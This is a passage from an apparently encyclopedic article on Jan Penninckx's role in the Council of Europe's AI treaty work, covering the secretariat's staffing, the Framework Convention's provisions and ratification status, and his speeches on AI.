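At first, AI had no unit of its own. The Council of Europe's July staff chart, *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2018), lists Kleijssen with the additional title of AI co-ordinator and Penninckx with only the Information Society Department. By April 2021, there was a Digital Development unit under Barbaro and Meneceur, who had both worked for CAHAI since its first meeting (Council of Europe, 2021 staff chart). It is uncertain whether they reported to Penninckx at that point or directly to Kleijssen.

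The unit also staffed the second committee, the CAI. Kristian Bartholin was head of Digital Development and secretary of the CAI from 2022, according to the OECD speaker biography *Kristian Bartholin*. Vadim Pak, a policy adviser in the unit, was the committee's administrator.

The Council of Europe's (2024) list of participants for the CAI's January 2024 meeting again puts Penninckx under a separate heading from the committee's secretariat. The secretariat may still have been part of his department, because his heading also includes Hanne Juncher, a director, and may only separate senior managers from the people who ran the meeting.

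The evidence is stronger from 1 February 2024, when a Council of Europe staff chart gave Penninckx a new title, head of Digital Development and Governance, and listed Bartholin as head of Digital Development. By July the renamed department led the organisation's work on standards for privacy, cybercrime and AI, according to a Council of Europe leaflet. It would be odd for a department with that name and task not to include Bartholin's unit, so Penninckx was very probably in charge of the treaty's staff for at least the three and a half months before its adoption.

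The chart also helps to date his late change of title, since the January list of participants still has him as head of the Information Society Department. The work seems to have changed along with the name, as the 2018 and 2021 charts include a media and internet governance division, but the 2024 chart shows no media division in the directorate general.

Penninckx headed the department, at least on paper, until the treaty was ready to sign. He was still on the Council of Europe's organisation chart of 1 September 2024, four days before the treaty opened for signature, although the European Seniors' Union had chosen him as its Secretary General in May. The chart already showed a new director general, so someone had updated it recently.

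### What the treaty requires

The Framework Convention covers AI systems from design to retirement. States that join must make sure the use of these systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and leaves the detailed rules to each party. People must have a way to complain if an AI system significantly affects their rights. Parties must also assess risks, act to reduce them, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

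The treaty does not cover national defence or most research, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It creates no court and provides for no fines. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will review how far states are putting it into practice.

The treaty's main compromise concerns private companies. Article 3 requires every party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Each party has to declare which it will do.

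Three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show how much room this leaves. Norway declared at signature, in a single sentence, that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures when it signed in May 2025 but did not specify them. In May 2026 the EU made the same choice as Norway, but said it would apply the principles and obligations through its own AI Act, supported by other EU laws. Regulators can enforce that legislation. The treaty should also create few new duties for European companies, since the AI Act already applies to them.

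The obvious criticism is that the treaty is weakest where most AI development takes place. A company could be subject to the full set of principles in Norway but to measures designed by the government in Ukraine. When the talks began in April 2022, civil society groups asked for a framework that "truly protects human rights" (ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022)). Letting governments choose their own measures is hard to reconcile with that request.

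Defenders of the treaty reply that no party may ignore companies altogether, and that a flexible rule can attract countries with very different laws. The United States, Japan, Canada and Israel have signed. In a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*, Allison Peters of the US State Department stressed the need to balance innovation with protecting rights. Their defence of the negotiators' choice is fair, but it depends on signatories ratifying the treaty, and so far they have not.

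On 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatures and one ratification, the EU's of 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which do not include the EU. Fifteen member states have signed, most recently Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania in 2026, but none has ratified. No EU country has signed separately, which leaves those ratifications to countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

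Since January 2026 a new steering committee on digital technologies, the CDNET, has been responsible for the treaty (CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*). It first met in April, after Penninckx had left the Council.

### What Penninckx has said about AI

Penninckx has usually treated AI as one part of a wider digital change. In Rome in 2019, he showed a slide listing three of the Helsinki conclusions: more research, ethical guidelines and self-regulation as additional tools, and transparency about algorithms. He left out the call for risk assessments, which was in the same paragraph as the line on transparency, and the call for effective supervision. The conclusions he chose were gentler, which suited a slide about co-operation with companies.

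His slides from May 2021 are gloomier, covering deepfakes, surveillance, disinformation and AI-powered propaganda. The material on propaganda came from a press report on forecasts by American intelligence agencies. Penninckx also asks whether machine learning and robotics will "make humans economically redundant". On a slide headed "AI selects my content", he uses Facebook's figures to show how far machines already decided what people could post. AI accounted for 99.5% of removals of terrorist content but only 38% of removals of hate speech, where context matters more. According to Penninckx, private life, freedom of expression and the right to take part in elections free from undue influence were at stake.

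The fullest transcript is of a keynote speech Penninckx gave at EuroDIG on 19 June 2023, during the treaty negotiations. He told an audience that included many young people that they should first decide "what type of society we want to create" and then what part digital technology should play in it. He asked about people's hopes for AI and about its "darker sides", without naming any. He also said that the Council of Europe was developing its AI instrument for use beyond Europe, as it had done with the cybercrime convention, and countries from outside Europe did take part in the negotiations. He gave no view in the speech on how to cover private companies, which was the most disputed question.

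After Penninckx moved to the European Seniors' Union, his emphasis shifted to what AI could do for older people. *Empowering Seniors in the Digital Age* (Penninckx, 2024), his slides for a talk in Helsinki on 14 November 2024, lists support from AI and better medical services among the advantages of technology. It also lists the risks of cybercrime, loss of privacy and disinformation, all familiar from his old department. In the June 2025 interview with the European Seniors' Union, he said that his years in the department had made him "acutely aware" of how digital developments affect every generation, and that older people must not be left behind.

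None of these slides, speeches and interviews covers people losing control of AI systems or AI causing a catastrophe. The closest is the question about economic redundancy, which concerns jobs. Penninckx may have said more aloud than the slides show, but the subject was also marginal in the circles where he worked. At the 2019 Helsinki conference, the legal scholar Karen Yeung called the challenges "possibly existential", by which she meant that technology could increasingly infer what people were thinking. At the session where Schneider recalled the origins of the AI work, the moderator said that privacy was a big concern for the audience but existential risks perhaps were not (Digital Watch).
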